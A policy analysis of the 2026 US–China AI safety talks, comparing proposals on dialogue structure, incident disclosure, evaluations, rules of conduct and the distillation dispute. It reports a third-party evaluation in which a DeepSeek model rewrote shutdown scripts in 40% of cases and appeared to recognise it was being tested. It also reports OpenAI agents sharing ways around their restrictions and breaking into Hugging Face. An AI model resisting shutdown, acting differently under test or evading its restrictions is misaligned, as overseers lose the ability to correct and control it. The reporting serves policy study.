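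Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, about three months after the break, but the military channels did not resume until after their next summit, a year later. That sequence supports CNAS's advice to focus on civilian applications, which CNAS argues would allow a more candid conversation by leaving out security matters. But dropping the military subgroups that Godek and Elmgren propose would exclude the incidents that are most dangerous to misread. A compromise would be to give the civilian and military subgroups separate calendars, so that Beijing could freeze one without automatically freezing the other.

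A permanent dialogue also gives each government something to withhold. If Washington comes to depend on the meetings, suspending them becomes an easy way for Beijing to show anger. Washington could suspend them too, though, and in September 2026 China seemed to want the talks more than the United States did.

Xi announced that he and Trump would build a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", a phrase missing from the White House's much shorter account of their meeting. *Trump meets Xi*, published in Bishop's newsletter Sinocism in May, warned that Beijing could later describe tighter technology controls as violations of this understanding. A permanent AI dialogue would be an obvious thing to suspend in protest, so the next break might come from a dispute about AI itself. A commentary from Tsinghua University describes one that was already building, in which American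 officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

Unofficial talks can keep some contact going when governments suspend official ones. R. David Edelman discusses the value of sustained dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He had by then spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, a period that included the 2022 rupture. Participants in such talks can pass on messages and maintain working relationships, but they can't report an incident on a government's behalf.

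### Expertise and authority

Regular meetings achieve little if the participants cannot act on what they hear. This is the Asia Society's main concern. Its analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the agencies that understand frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions about them, and the agencies with that power mostly can't test a model. The table lists the bodies that the analysis associates with each function a dialogue would need.

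| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Department of Energy | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| National security | National Security Agency; cybersecurity agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency |
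| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Access to the leader | Treasury, through Bessent | Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, members of the party's top leadership |

CAISI, a small office within the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. A CAISI delegate might therefore know more than anyone else at the table but be allowed to share very little of it.

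The American officials who have shown they can get a model withdrawn are the ones who run export controls, which nearly every American proposal would keep out of the talks. The reviews in the June executive order are voluntary and give the government at most 30 days with a model before its release. The most forceful intervention of 2026 was an export control order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount, and the government later lifted the controls on Fable.

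China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires developers of large language models to pass security assessments, and AI services gain clearance mainly through its registration system. This gives it more formal authority than any American agency has, but its core work is controlling online content and data. China's closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that was formed in 2025. The network does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, so inviting its researchers would be awkward.

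The right delegates depend on the subject. If the talks begin with CBRNe threats, as Kimmel's survey suggests, the Department of Energy becomes hard to leave out. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons. If the talks begin with cyberattacks, the National Security Agency has the most relevant knowledge. But it is also a spy agency that conducts its own cyber operations, and the Asia Society doubts that it belongs in the early meetings.

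The Asia Society analysis argues that the Geneva channel ended because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, leaving no institution with the technical capacity and authority to continue it. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue is evidence against that explanation. It brought together dozens of agencies from the two governments, and a new president still dropped it within months. Capable agencies can carry out the work of a dialogue only if their leaders approve it.

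### Ministers and experts

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts together because they, like Singer, think the delegations in Geneva were mismatched. The Asia Society says instead that both sides lacked technical expertise. The two Americans in charge held technology posts at the White House and the State Department, and neither office tests models, which lends some support to the Asia Society's account. If that account is right, Washington has to change its own delegation too, and can't just repeat its earlier choice and ask Beijing to match it.

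In July MacCarthy and Schonander also reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and worried that this would make the first meeting too political. But Cai oversees the internet regulator and Xi listens to him, so warnings about AI that pass through the regulator probably reach the top leadership quickly. His presence would help a dialogue meant to produce decisions, provided that someone beside him understood the evidence.

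The governments instead chose two men who handle economic relations. Bessent has the president's authority to lead the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of, but the Treasury has little history in AI policy and his staff is small. He Lifeng keeps some influence in the NDRC, but the security agencies, the internet regulator and the military do not answer to him. These chairs can secure a summit announcement but are less suited to comparing how their countries test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

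It would be sensible for chairs of this rank to meet once or twice a year and for each to have a permanent deputy from a technical agency. The two deputies would meet much more often and preserve knowledge of the dialogue from one administration to the next. They would start almost from nothing, because American officials, including those at CAISI, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers. Some of those researchers already know Western colleagues through unofficial talks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped to convene the Chinese association, has signed joint statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI. The Asia Society plans to watch whether Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations, joins the Chinese team.

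### Asking the public first

Companies, universities and independent research groups have much of the knowledge that negotiators need, and Kimmel wants the governments to consult them before setting an agenda. The precedent is the US–China Board of Trade, a process agreed in May through which each country identifies tariffs it could cut on non-strategic goods. After the Beijing summit, the US government invited public comments on how the board should work. Kimmel would invite comments on AI in the same way, asking which safety efforts will suffer if the other country's government takes no part, what early warning signs the latest open-weight models show, and which practices industry supports that both governments might endorse.

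Kimmel calls this an "early – and easy – win". It would be cheap and would bring in people who never get invited to Track II meetings. A public record would also make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody warned them about a risk.

Trade is an easier subject for this kind of exercise, however. An importer can explain in a page what a tariff costs and loses nothing by making that public. An AI company that has found a dangerous weakness in a model has good reasons to keep it out of a public file, which Chinese officials, criminals and competitors could read. This problem most affects the second of Kimmel's questions, and some answers to it would need to be submitted confidentially. Companies would also be tempted to recommend the practices they already follow, so their answers would give the government a useful picture of what industry will accept but a less reliable one of what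 safety requires.

Consultation also does little to speed up a new body. When Bessent and He met on 20 September, four months after the Beijing summit, they were still discussing plans to "operationalize" the Board of Trade, as Lawder and Slodkowski (2026) report in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*. An AI dialogue that waited for public comments could easily take as long. It would make more sense to hold the first meeting before the comments are in and use them to plan the second.

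Godek and Elmgren go further and would seat industry representatives in the subgroups. Companies could then correct technical mistakes as they arise, which written comments can't do. But Beijing already sees the leading American laboratories as closely tied to the US national security state, and seating their staff on the American side would strengthen that impression. The companies also have commercial disputes with their Chinese rivals, especially over distillation, and would find it hard to keep these out of the talks. Inviting the companies to particular technical sessions and leaving decisions to officials would provide most of the benefit. Kimmel also wants governments to make the final decisions.

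## Showing each other the risks, and keeping trade out of it

A dialogue between two distrustful governments needs a goal both can accept. In the second week of September, Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, proposed a modest one in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Thorbecke argued that the talks would succeed if each government could see what the other fears about AI and how it is addressing those fears. Thorbecke also wanted the two governments to keep AI safety separate from tariffs, chips and the rest of their economic contest.

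### Visibility without trust

The leaders of American AI companies warn of catastrophe but keep building, and they often say they can't stop because of China. Thorbecke suspects that they feel more pressure from one another than from China. But as long as each country knows little about the other's precautions, suspicion of the other remains an easy excuse to rush.

Thorbecke takes much of the argument from Matt Sheehan, who directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment together with Singer. The reasoning of Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, runs roughly like this:

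1. Both governments consider AI critical to their contest for supremacy, so they probably can't agree on binding limits with real force at present.
2. Each still has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, because one would damage its national security whatever the other country did.
3. The most important decisions on safety are therefore domestic, and self-interest drives them.
4. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume that there are none, which feeds the race.
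5. Contact between the two sides can replace that assumption with information, and can also make each side better at building AI safely.

Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". The two countries would work on the same problem separately, and he would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

American officials can do all this without taking Chinese officials at their word. Sheehan wants them to gain confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, which is easier to judge than its intentions. A Chinese official's claim that Beijing takes some danger "very seriously" is little evidence by itself, but by asking detailed questions over several meetings, American officials can usually tell whether anyone has thought hard about the danger and tried to build safeguards. This seems right, but given the gap between expertise and authority in both countries, a well-informed delegation is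 weak evidence that a company about to release a model listens to the experts.

Self-interest also has a limit that Sheehan's argument does not fully address. He notes that an AI catastrophe could spill across borders, so the country taking a risk would bear only part of the harm. Each government acting for itself would then take fewer precautions than the two would choose together. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

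A bigger difficulty is that visibility addresses only one of two reasons to race. A government may cut corners because it thinks its rival is careless, or because it fears that its rival will get ahead. Learning that Chinese laboratories test their models thoroughly would address the first worry but not the second. Thorbecke also suspects that American companies are mainly racing each other. If so, better knowledge of China would remove an excuse for racing but leave most of the pressure in place.

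### Disclosing incidents

Thorbecke would start with transparency, and the column's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if the company had not disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. He called for "100x more transparency in AI".

An account of an incident can show outsiders what AI systems do under real conditions and how the defenders coped. In this case, Xiao recounts that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the American agents, which doesn't fit what either country usually says about the other.

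Disclosing an incident can hurt whoever does it. Details can help attackers, as they could in the public comments that Kimmel proposes, so the victim has to repair the weakness before publishing much about it. Companies that disclose honestly can also look less safe than those that disclose less. Suppose American companies disclose ten incidents in a year and Chinese companies disclose one. Chinese systems might be safer, or Chinese companies might be reporting fewer of the incidents they find, or detecting fewer. Readers in either capital can pick the explanation that fits their suspicions. Voluntary disclosure would therefore do more to calm the race if companies in both countries disclosed at similar rates.

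### Publishing safety evaluations

Evaluations can reveal a danger before it causes an incident. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from one. It came out in late November, two months after the talks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

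Concordia tested the model for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and for harmful manipulation and loss of control. It found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model did better than human baselines on some biology benchmarks. In the loss-of-control tests, it rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% when Concordia added further protections.

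Guardrails mattered just as much when Concordia attacked the model's safeguards with adaptive attacks. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, and guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. This may be the most useful result in the assessment for a foreign government. DeepSeek can put guardrails on its own service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so an official who looked only at the guarded version would badly underestimate the risk.

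The shutdown figures warrant more caution because Concordia reports that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, particularly on benchmarks of this kind. It may behave differently in ordinary use, so 40% is a poor estimate of what would happen there.

Results like these give a criminal little practical help, because Concordia's summary describes how far the safeguards weakened without explaining how to defeat them. The greater risk in sharing them is strategic. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. An American official could take that as evidence that export controls are holding China back, and could have cited high scores as a reason to tighten them. Beijing has a motive to keep either result private as long as it expects Washington to use safety data in the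 chip dispute, so keeping the two separate, as Thorbecke demands, also matters for getting risks disclosed.

Companies' evaluations of their own models are less informative. Concordia complained in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that they are not standardised or independently verified. It has built a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. China also has evaluators closer to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

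Sharing the methods behind an evaluation is riskier than sharing the result, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the risk varies a good deal between areas of safety work. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

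That approach is sensible, but there is no common scale for measuring the two percentages. The balance can also look different to a company than to a government. A method that stops a model from ignoring its instructions makes the model both safer and a better product. If a technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan would have the experts discuss their general approach to testing instead.

Sheehan thinks China could learn from the longer American record in frontier safety research. He thinks the United States could learn from China's regulators, who he believes built their registration and testing system without dramatically slowing innovation, though he does not want Washington to copy that system.

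### More unofficial talks

Thorbecke also wants many more Track 1.5 and Track II meetings than the dozen that Chinese and Western groups have held since 2023. Participants can say things there that a company would not publish, such as which risks they think their own country neglects. Such contacts continued after the September talks, when a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October to brief technical staff and other employees, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

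These meetings may show that the two countries fear different things. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly regarding AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether AI could threaten humanity. An American negotiator who assumed that Beijing shared the worst American fears would misjudge what China was willing to give up.

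The participants take most of the risk. An expert may accidentally reveal an unpublished method, or attract suspicion at home just by attending. Xiao writes that direct contact between American and Chinese researchers is increasingly limited, and that people need to be able to take part without making their future travel harder. He suggests meeting online or in third countries. A person quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* says it has also become difficult to get senior Western figures to engage with China on AI. More meetings would help less if the same few willing people attended them all.

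### What the figures on China measure

Thorbecke relies on Concordia's annual report on AI safety in China to show that China's approach is changing. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition on 14 July. Thorbecke uses one figure to show growing concern among researchers and another to criticise Chinese companies. In October the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a stricter count of what the companies disclose.

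| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia, research | Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in a month | About 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 |
| Concordia, companies | Ten leading Chinese developers over one year | Five reported safety results with at least one release |
| SemiAnalysis | 857 models that nine Chinese companies released from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 31 had a published safety result, nine of them by launch |

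The rise in papers is 58%, which Thorbecke rounds to 60%. The exact percentage isn't reliable, because it compares two single months and monthly totals of this size can easily vary by six to eight papers by chance. The growth is probably real, since Concordia's earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 papers a month.

A count of papers shows what researchers choose to work on, but not whether the work is good or whether any developer uses it. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that 20 of the 28 main research groups Concordia identified are at universities. The Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about one paper in ten. Independent researchers may have little part in the growth in papers. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that they have "basically no money". The total also depends on what Concordia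 counts as frontier safety, and without a figure for all Chinese AI research, nobody can tell whether safety's share of it has grown.

The two counts of company disclosures can both be true because Concordia counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts models. Concordia found that half of the developers had published something, while SemiAnalysis found published results for only 3.6% of the models, a figure that China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays from Reuters. If ten developers each release 20 models in a year and five of them publish results for one model each, half of the developers have reported results, but for only 2.5% of the models.

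Concordia's measure is generous because a company qualifies with a single evaluation, even a superficial one. SemiAnalysis' measure is probably too harsh because it goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and weights every release equally, although developers have less reason to test small models for catastrophic risks. The more useful figure may be the share of models whose results were available at or before launch, which was 1.1%, or nine models. An evaluation published months later can still inform a rival government, but people will already have downloaded the model.

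Neither count measures how much testing was done. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models but acknowledged that companies might have tested them privately. The Chinese government may also hold unpublished results from the assessments its regulators require, though those assessments grew out of rules on online content and may cover little about weapons or loss of control. American officials could ask about such testing in a dialogue and would learn something from the answer, even without seeing the results.

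The low figures also reveal a risk in Thorbecke's plan. Better visibility reduces suspicion only if what each side sees is reassuring, and an American hawk could cite 3.6% as proof that Chinese companies are reckless. Thorbecke argues that the companies should improve their practices and that Beijing should demand more of them if it wants to help write global rules. Investors in both countries should also push for this, since a disaster would devastate markets that depend heavily on the AI boom. By December, safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor issue, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

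### Why Thorbecke wants trade kept out

Before the talks, Beijing's most visible worry was about American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Kimmel notes that an opinion article in Chinese state media claimed Washington had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In July Xi called for AI to remain under human control and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls, so Chinese officials can easily imagine AI safety being used the same way.

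Many Americans have the opposite worry, that China will offer promises about safety in return for chips. Sheehan objects to such a bargain because making AI safe is a continuing technical problem, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. He would walk away from the talks if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted. Singer had given the same advice in a Carnegie Endowment commentary in May.

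People who wrote about the talks widely agree that chips should stay off the agenda, but they disagree about what either government may do about chips outside the talks.

| Author | Trade chips for safety in the talks? | Restrictions outside the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Thorbecke | No | No specific advice |
| Sheehan | No | No specific advice |
| McGuire | No | Tighten export controls as far as possible |
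| Xiao | Does not propose it | Avoid new ones just before a dialogue |

### McGuire's case for pressure

In May, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called for "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure." McGuire describes three ways to get Beijing to accept limits, which it refuses to do while it thinks it can catch up. Washington could loosen its controls and hope China behaves well, or wait for a frightening AI crisis. It could also widen the American lead until Beijing sees American AI as a grave threat and wants to negotiate restraints on it. McGuire considers only the last option responsible.

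He believes the pressure would work because China depends on American computing power. He estimates that Chinese production in 2026 will amount to only about 2% of the AI computing power of American companies. Chinese developers make up part of the gap by smuggling chips, buying those the rules still allow, and renting access to others through the cloud, so closing these loopholes would hurt them.

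A May commentary in Townhall (2026) also blamed the failure in Geneva on a lack of American leverage, and argued that Washington now had some. Bessent seemed to agree that strength made talks possible, saying that the United States could discuss safety "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*).

The size of that lead is disputed. McGuire puts it at eight months, but the same Institute for Peace & Diplomacy article cites Stanford researchers who concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council and a colleague of McGuire's, supported the controls in 2023 because they seemed likely to keep frontier AI out of China's reach. By 2026 he was arguing in The Wire China that they had failed. McGuire can reply that Washington never enforced them properly, and the loopholes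 he lists lend that reply some support. But then his prediction depends on stronger enforcement than the United States has yet achieved.

His historical example is also awkward for his argument, because it fits his second route, a shared fright, better than the one he recommends. McGuire points out that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons well before the crisis, and by McGuire's account that lead had not brought an agreement.

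Even if pressure got China to negotiate, the United States would have to offer something. McGuire expects China to accept limits because it would want constraints on American AI in return. But if the United States were two years ahead, it would be less inclined to accept those constraints, and McGuire does not explain why it would give up part of its lead.

Sheehan and Thorbecke also reply that a longer American lead would take years to build and might never lead to an agreement, while the two countries could start exchanging information about current models now. McGuire denies only that such an exchange could produce reliable commitments, and Sheehan largely agrees that it couldn't at present.

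### Xiao's case for restraint

Xiao, at Tsinghua, argues that pressure damages even a modest exchange. The Chinese company Moonshot AI shocked Silicon Valley by releasing Kimi K3, and Washington began debating whether Chinese companies had used distillation to copy American models. Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The United States had also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on security grounds.

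Xiao fears a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the dialogue before it produces anything. Experts on both sides already know how to discuss many of the technical questions, so Xiao sees the main obstacles as political. On this account, if the American government asks China to be open about frontier risks while treating Chinese frontier models as a strategic threat, it can expect guarded answers. Xiao also criticises Beijing, which has called for substantive talks without publicly setting out its own agenda.

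McGuire's best answer would be that such restraint gives China something on trade in return for talking about safety, which is close to the bargain everyone claims to reject. The September talks also lend him some support, since the export controls and the threat of sanctions did not keep China away.

Xiao could reply that attendance is a poor test. The exchange that Thorbecke and Sheehan want depends on officials and researchers volunteering what worries them, and people can attend a meeting without doing that. Xiao's request is also narrower than a halt to export controls, since it mainly concerns new measures just before a dialogue. Washington could easily meet it by announcing routine restrictions a few weeks earlier or later, but not when it had to stop an urgent leak of technology. By late October China had introduced its own AI export controls, so Beijing faced a similar choice.

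The choice of Bessent and He Lifeng made it harder to keep safety separate from trade, because the separation now depended on the two officials with the most opportunity to link them.

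## Shared rules of conduct and the dispute over copied models

Thorbecke's plan would let each government see the other's precautions without telling either of them what to do. Imran Khalid wanted rules. Six days before the talks, Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, called for agreement on three matters:

- which kinds of civilian infrastructure should stay off limits;
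- what the vendors that sell access to AI models must detect, log and report;
- what each side should do when an autonomous system does something that neither government ordered.

Khalid describes two items on the reported American agenda, monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and getting laboratories to police themselves, as problems for both governments. Khalid calls the complaint about distillation a grievance and warns that if it sets the tone for the talks, the United States will leave "with nothing it came for".

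The essay's examples of danger are American. In the spring of 2026, agents from OpenAI took over a defunct German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions and notes on using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in this or in the later Hugging Face break-in. In June, TechCrunch reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working inside the agency. Meanwhile, officials in Washington were warning that China would one day have a model like Mythos. Khalid thinks it is hopeless to ask China to give up a capability that the United States is using.

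That is a fair objection to one-sided demands, but it also makes Khalid's own proposal harder to achieve. A government preparing a new weapon has to decide which targets it will promise not to attack, and its cyber agencies will want to keep that list short.

### The espionage case and the rules for vendors

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Khalid accepts that this case belongs on the agenda, but uses it to argue against relying on export restrictions. The group used an American model through a commercial interface, and Anthropic caught them. Khalid argues that screening customers by nationality would not have stopped them.

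Later events support that argument. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, apparently with little effect, according to Deccan Chronicle. When the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

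Khalid is less convincing in arguing that rules on detection and reporting might have stopped the spies, and that such rules "only work if both capitals write them". Anthropic caught the group without any such agreement, and Washington could impose reporting duties on American vendors by itself. The better reason for a joint rule is that attackers expelled from an American service can move to a Chinese one.

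Attackers can also download an open-weight model and run it on private computers, where no vendor can log its use. A reporting rule would therefore cover most of what the leading American companies sell, but only the part of the Chinese industry that hosts models for customers. It would also work badly against spies, because a Chinese vendor would be reporting a state operation to the state that ordered it. Criminals and terrorists are more likely targets, and Kimmel expects the two governments' interests to align against them.

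The American side already has some of what such a rule needs. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify US officials when it finds significant patterns of misuse or serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). It also promised to show officials its threat reports before publishing them. Chinese vendors could do the same with their own regulator, and the two governments could exchange summaries. One obstacle is that a company can detect misuse only by watching what its customers do, and the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian had just accused Claude of covert monitoring.

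### What the chip sales prove

Khalid says Washington has already tried to hold China back by restricting hardware, and failed. In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China and took 25% of the proceeds. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the decision did not cover the company's most advanced Blackwell chips. Beijing told customs agents to block the H200s and told Chinese companies to hold their orders. According to Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, its share of the Chinese market for AI chips had already fallen from 95% to zero. Khalid says China had stopped needing the chips by the time Washington made the concession.

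Beijing's refusal is good evidence that it will make real sacrifices to become self-sufficient, so Khalid is probably right that it won't trade that goal for market access. But the refusal does little to show that Chinese companies no longer needed the chips, since a government can stop customers from buying a product they still want.

The American terms also discouraged buyers. Washington required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Fudan University's commentary says such conditions heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Nearly a year after the decision, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers who are short of computing power because they can pay once for an expensive answer from an American model and reuse it many times (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*,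 2026). Developers with enough chips would have less reason to do this.

### Rules of conduct have been tried before

Governments have already tried an agreement on conduct toward infrastructure, contrary to Khalid's claim that this easy option has "never been tried". In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior online. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. That December the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

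Presidents Obama and Xi made a separate pledge in September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time. The security firm FireEye reported a sharp drop by mid-2016 but said the decline began in 2014, before the two presidents met. By late 2018, American officials said openly that China had broken its commitment, and the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign that it tied to China's Ministry of State Security. Kimmel sees the wording as the weakness, because neither side trusts the other to judge "intent".

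The UN norms have lasted longer on paper. A later group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, but UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021. It is less clear that states follow them. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, whom they called Volt Typhoon, had hidden inside the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. Beijing denied it. On 26 August 2026, less than four weeks before the talks, the FBI, NSA and CNMF made a similar accusation about another group in an advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

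The norm prohibits damage, so a hacker who enters a power company's network and waits has arguably not broken it. An agreement that improved on the 2015 norm would have to ban the intrusion itself, and each military would lose access that it may want in a war. Reaffirming the old norm would be much easier but would change very little.

Khalid is more convincing about autonomous systems. The UN norm and the Obama–Xi pledge cover what a state conducts or knowingly supports, so neither fits an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. The nearest precedent is another of the 2015 norms, which asks states to respond when another country requests help against malicious activity coming from their territory. Negotiators could adapt it by dropping the word "malicious". If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington would have to make sure that the company stopped them, preserved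 the records and helped the hospital recover, whatever the cause. Chinese officials could check most of this themselves. Such a rule would avoid the argument about intent that ruined the 2015 pledge.

### Fifteen days, or thirty-seven

Khalid considers distillation the agenda item "most likely to poison the meeting" and thinks the American case on it is weak. That case concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3.

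| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users after the US order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accuses Moonshot of copying Fable |
| 8 September | Three US agencies publish an advisory on distillation |
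| 14 September | Foreign Policy in Focus publishes Khalid's essay |

Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had run a covert industrial campaign. CyberScoop reports that he did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot said that K3's abilities came from its own architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for his claim.

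Khalid mainly argues that fifteen days is too little time to collect Fable's answers, train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them and release it. The essay quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there was "just not even frankly time" because Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. China's Commerce Ministry also cited the "extremely short interval" between releases, in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown research centre, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

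Hancock's date is wrong because Fable 5 was open to general users for three days in June before Anthropic suspended it. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after that first release, but Moonshot could have queried Fable 5 through normal channels on only about 18 of those days. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Moonshot could have been training on whatever it had already collected.

Three days may be enough to collect useful material. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reportedly redirected its distillation to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. The amount of material can also be small. In an academic project that Reuters reviewed, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples, which they used to train an existing Alibaba model further. A company with a far larger model would probably want many more examples, but it could add them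 late, after finishing the longest and most expensive part of the training. The timing therefore doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5, though none of this proves that it did.

Even if Moonshot didn't use Fable to train K3, it may have used earlier Claude models. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers. The fifteen-day argument answers Kratsios's specific accusation about Fable, but not the broader one that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

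Khalid cites a better argument from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who says every laboratory would already be at the frontier if copying a model's outputs were enough. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios himself argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last. Both points suggest that distillation alone can't produce a leading model. It could still save a capable company a lot of time and money.

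### The advisory and the Reuters review

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), on 8 September, twelve days before the talks and before Khalid's essay appeared. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

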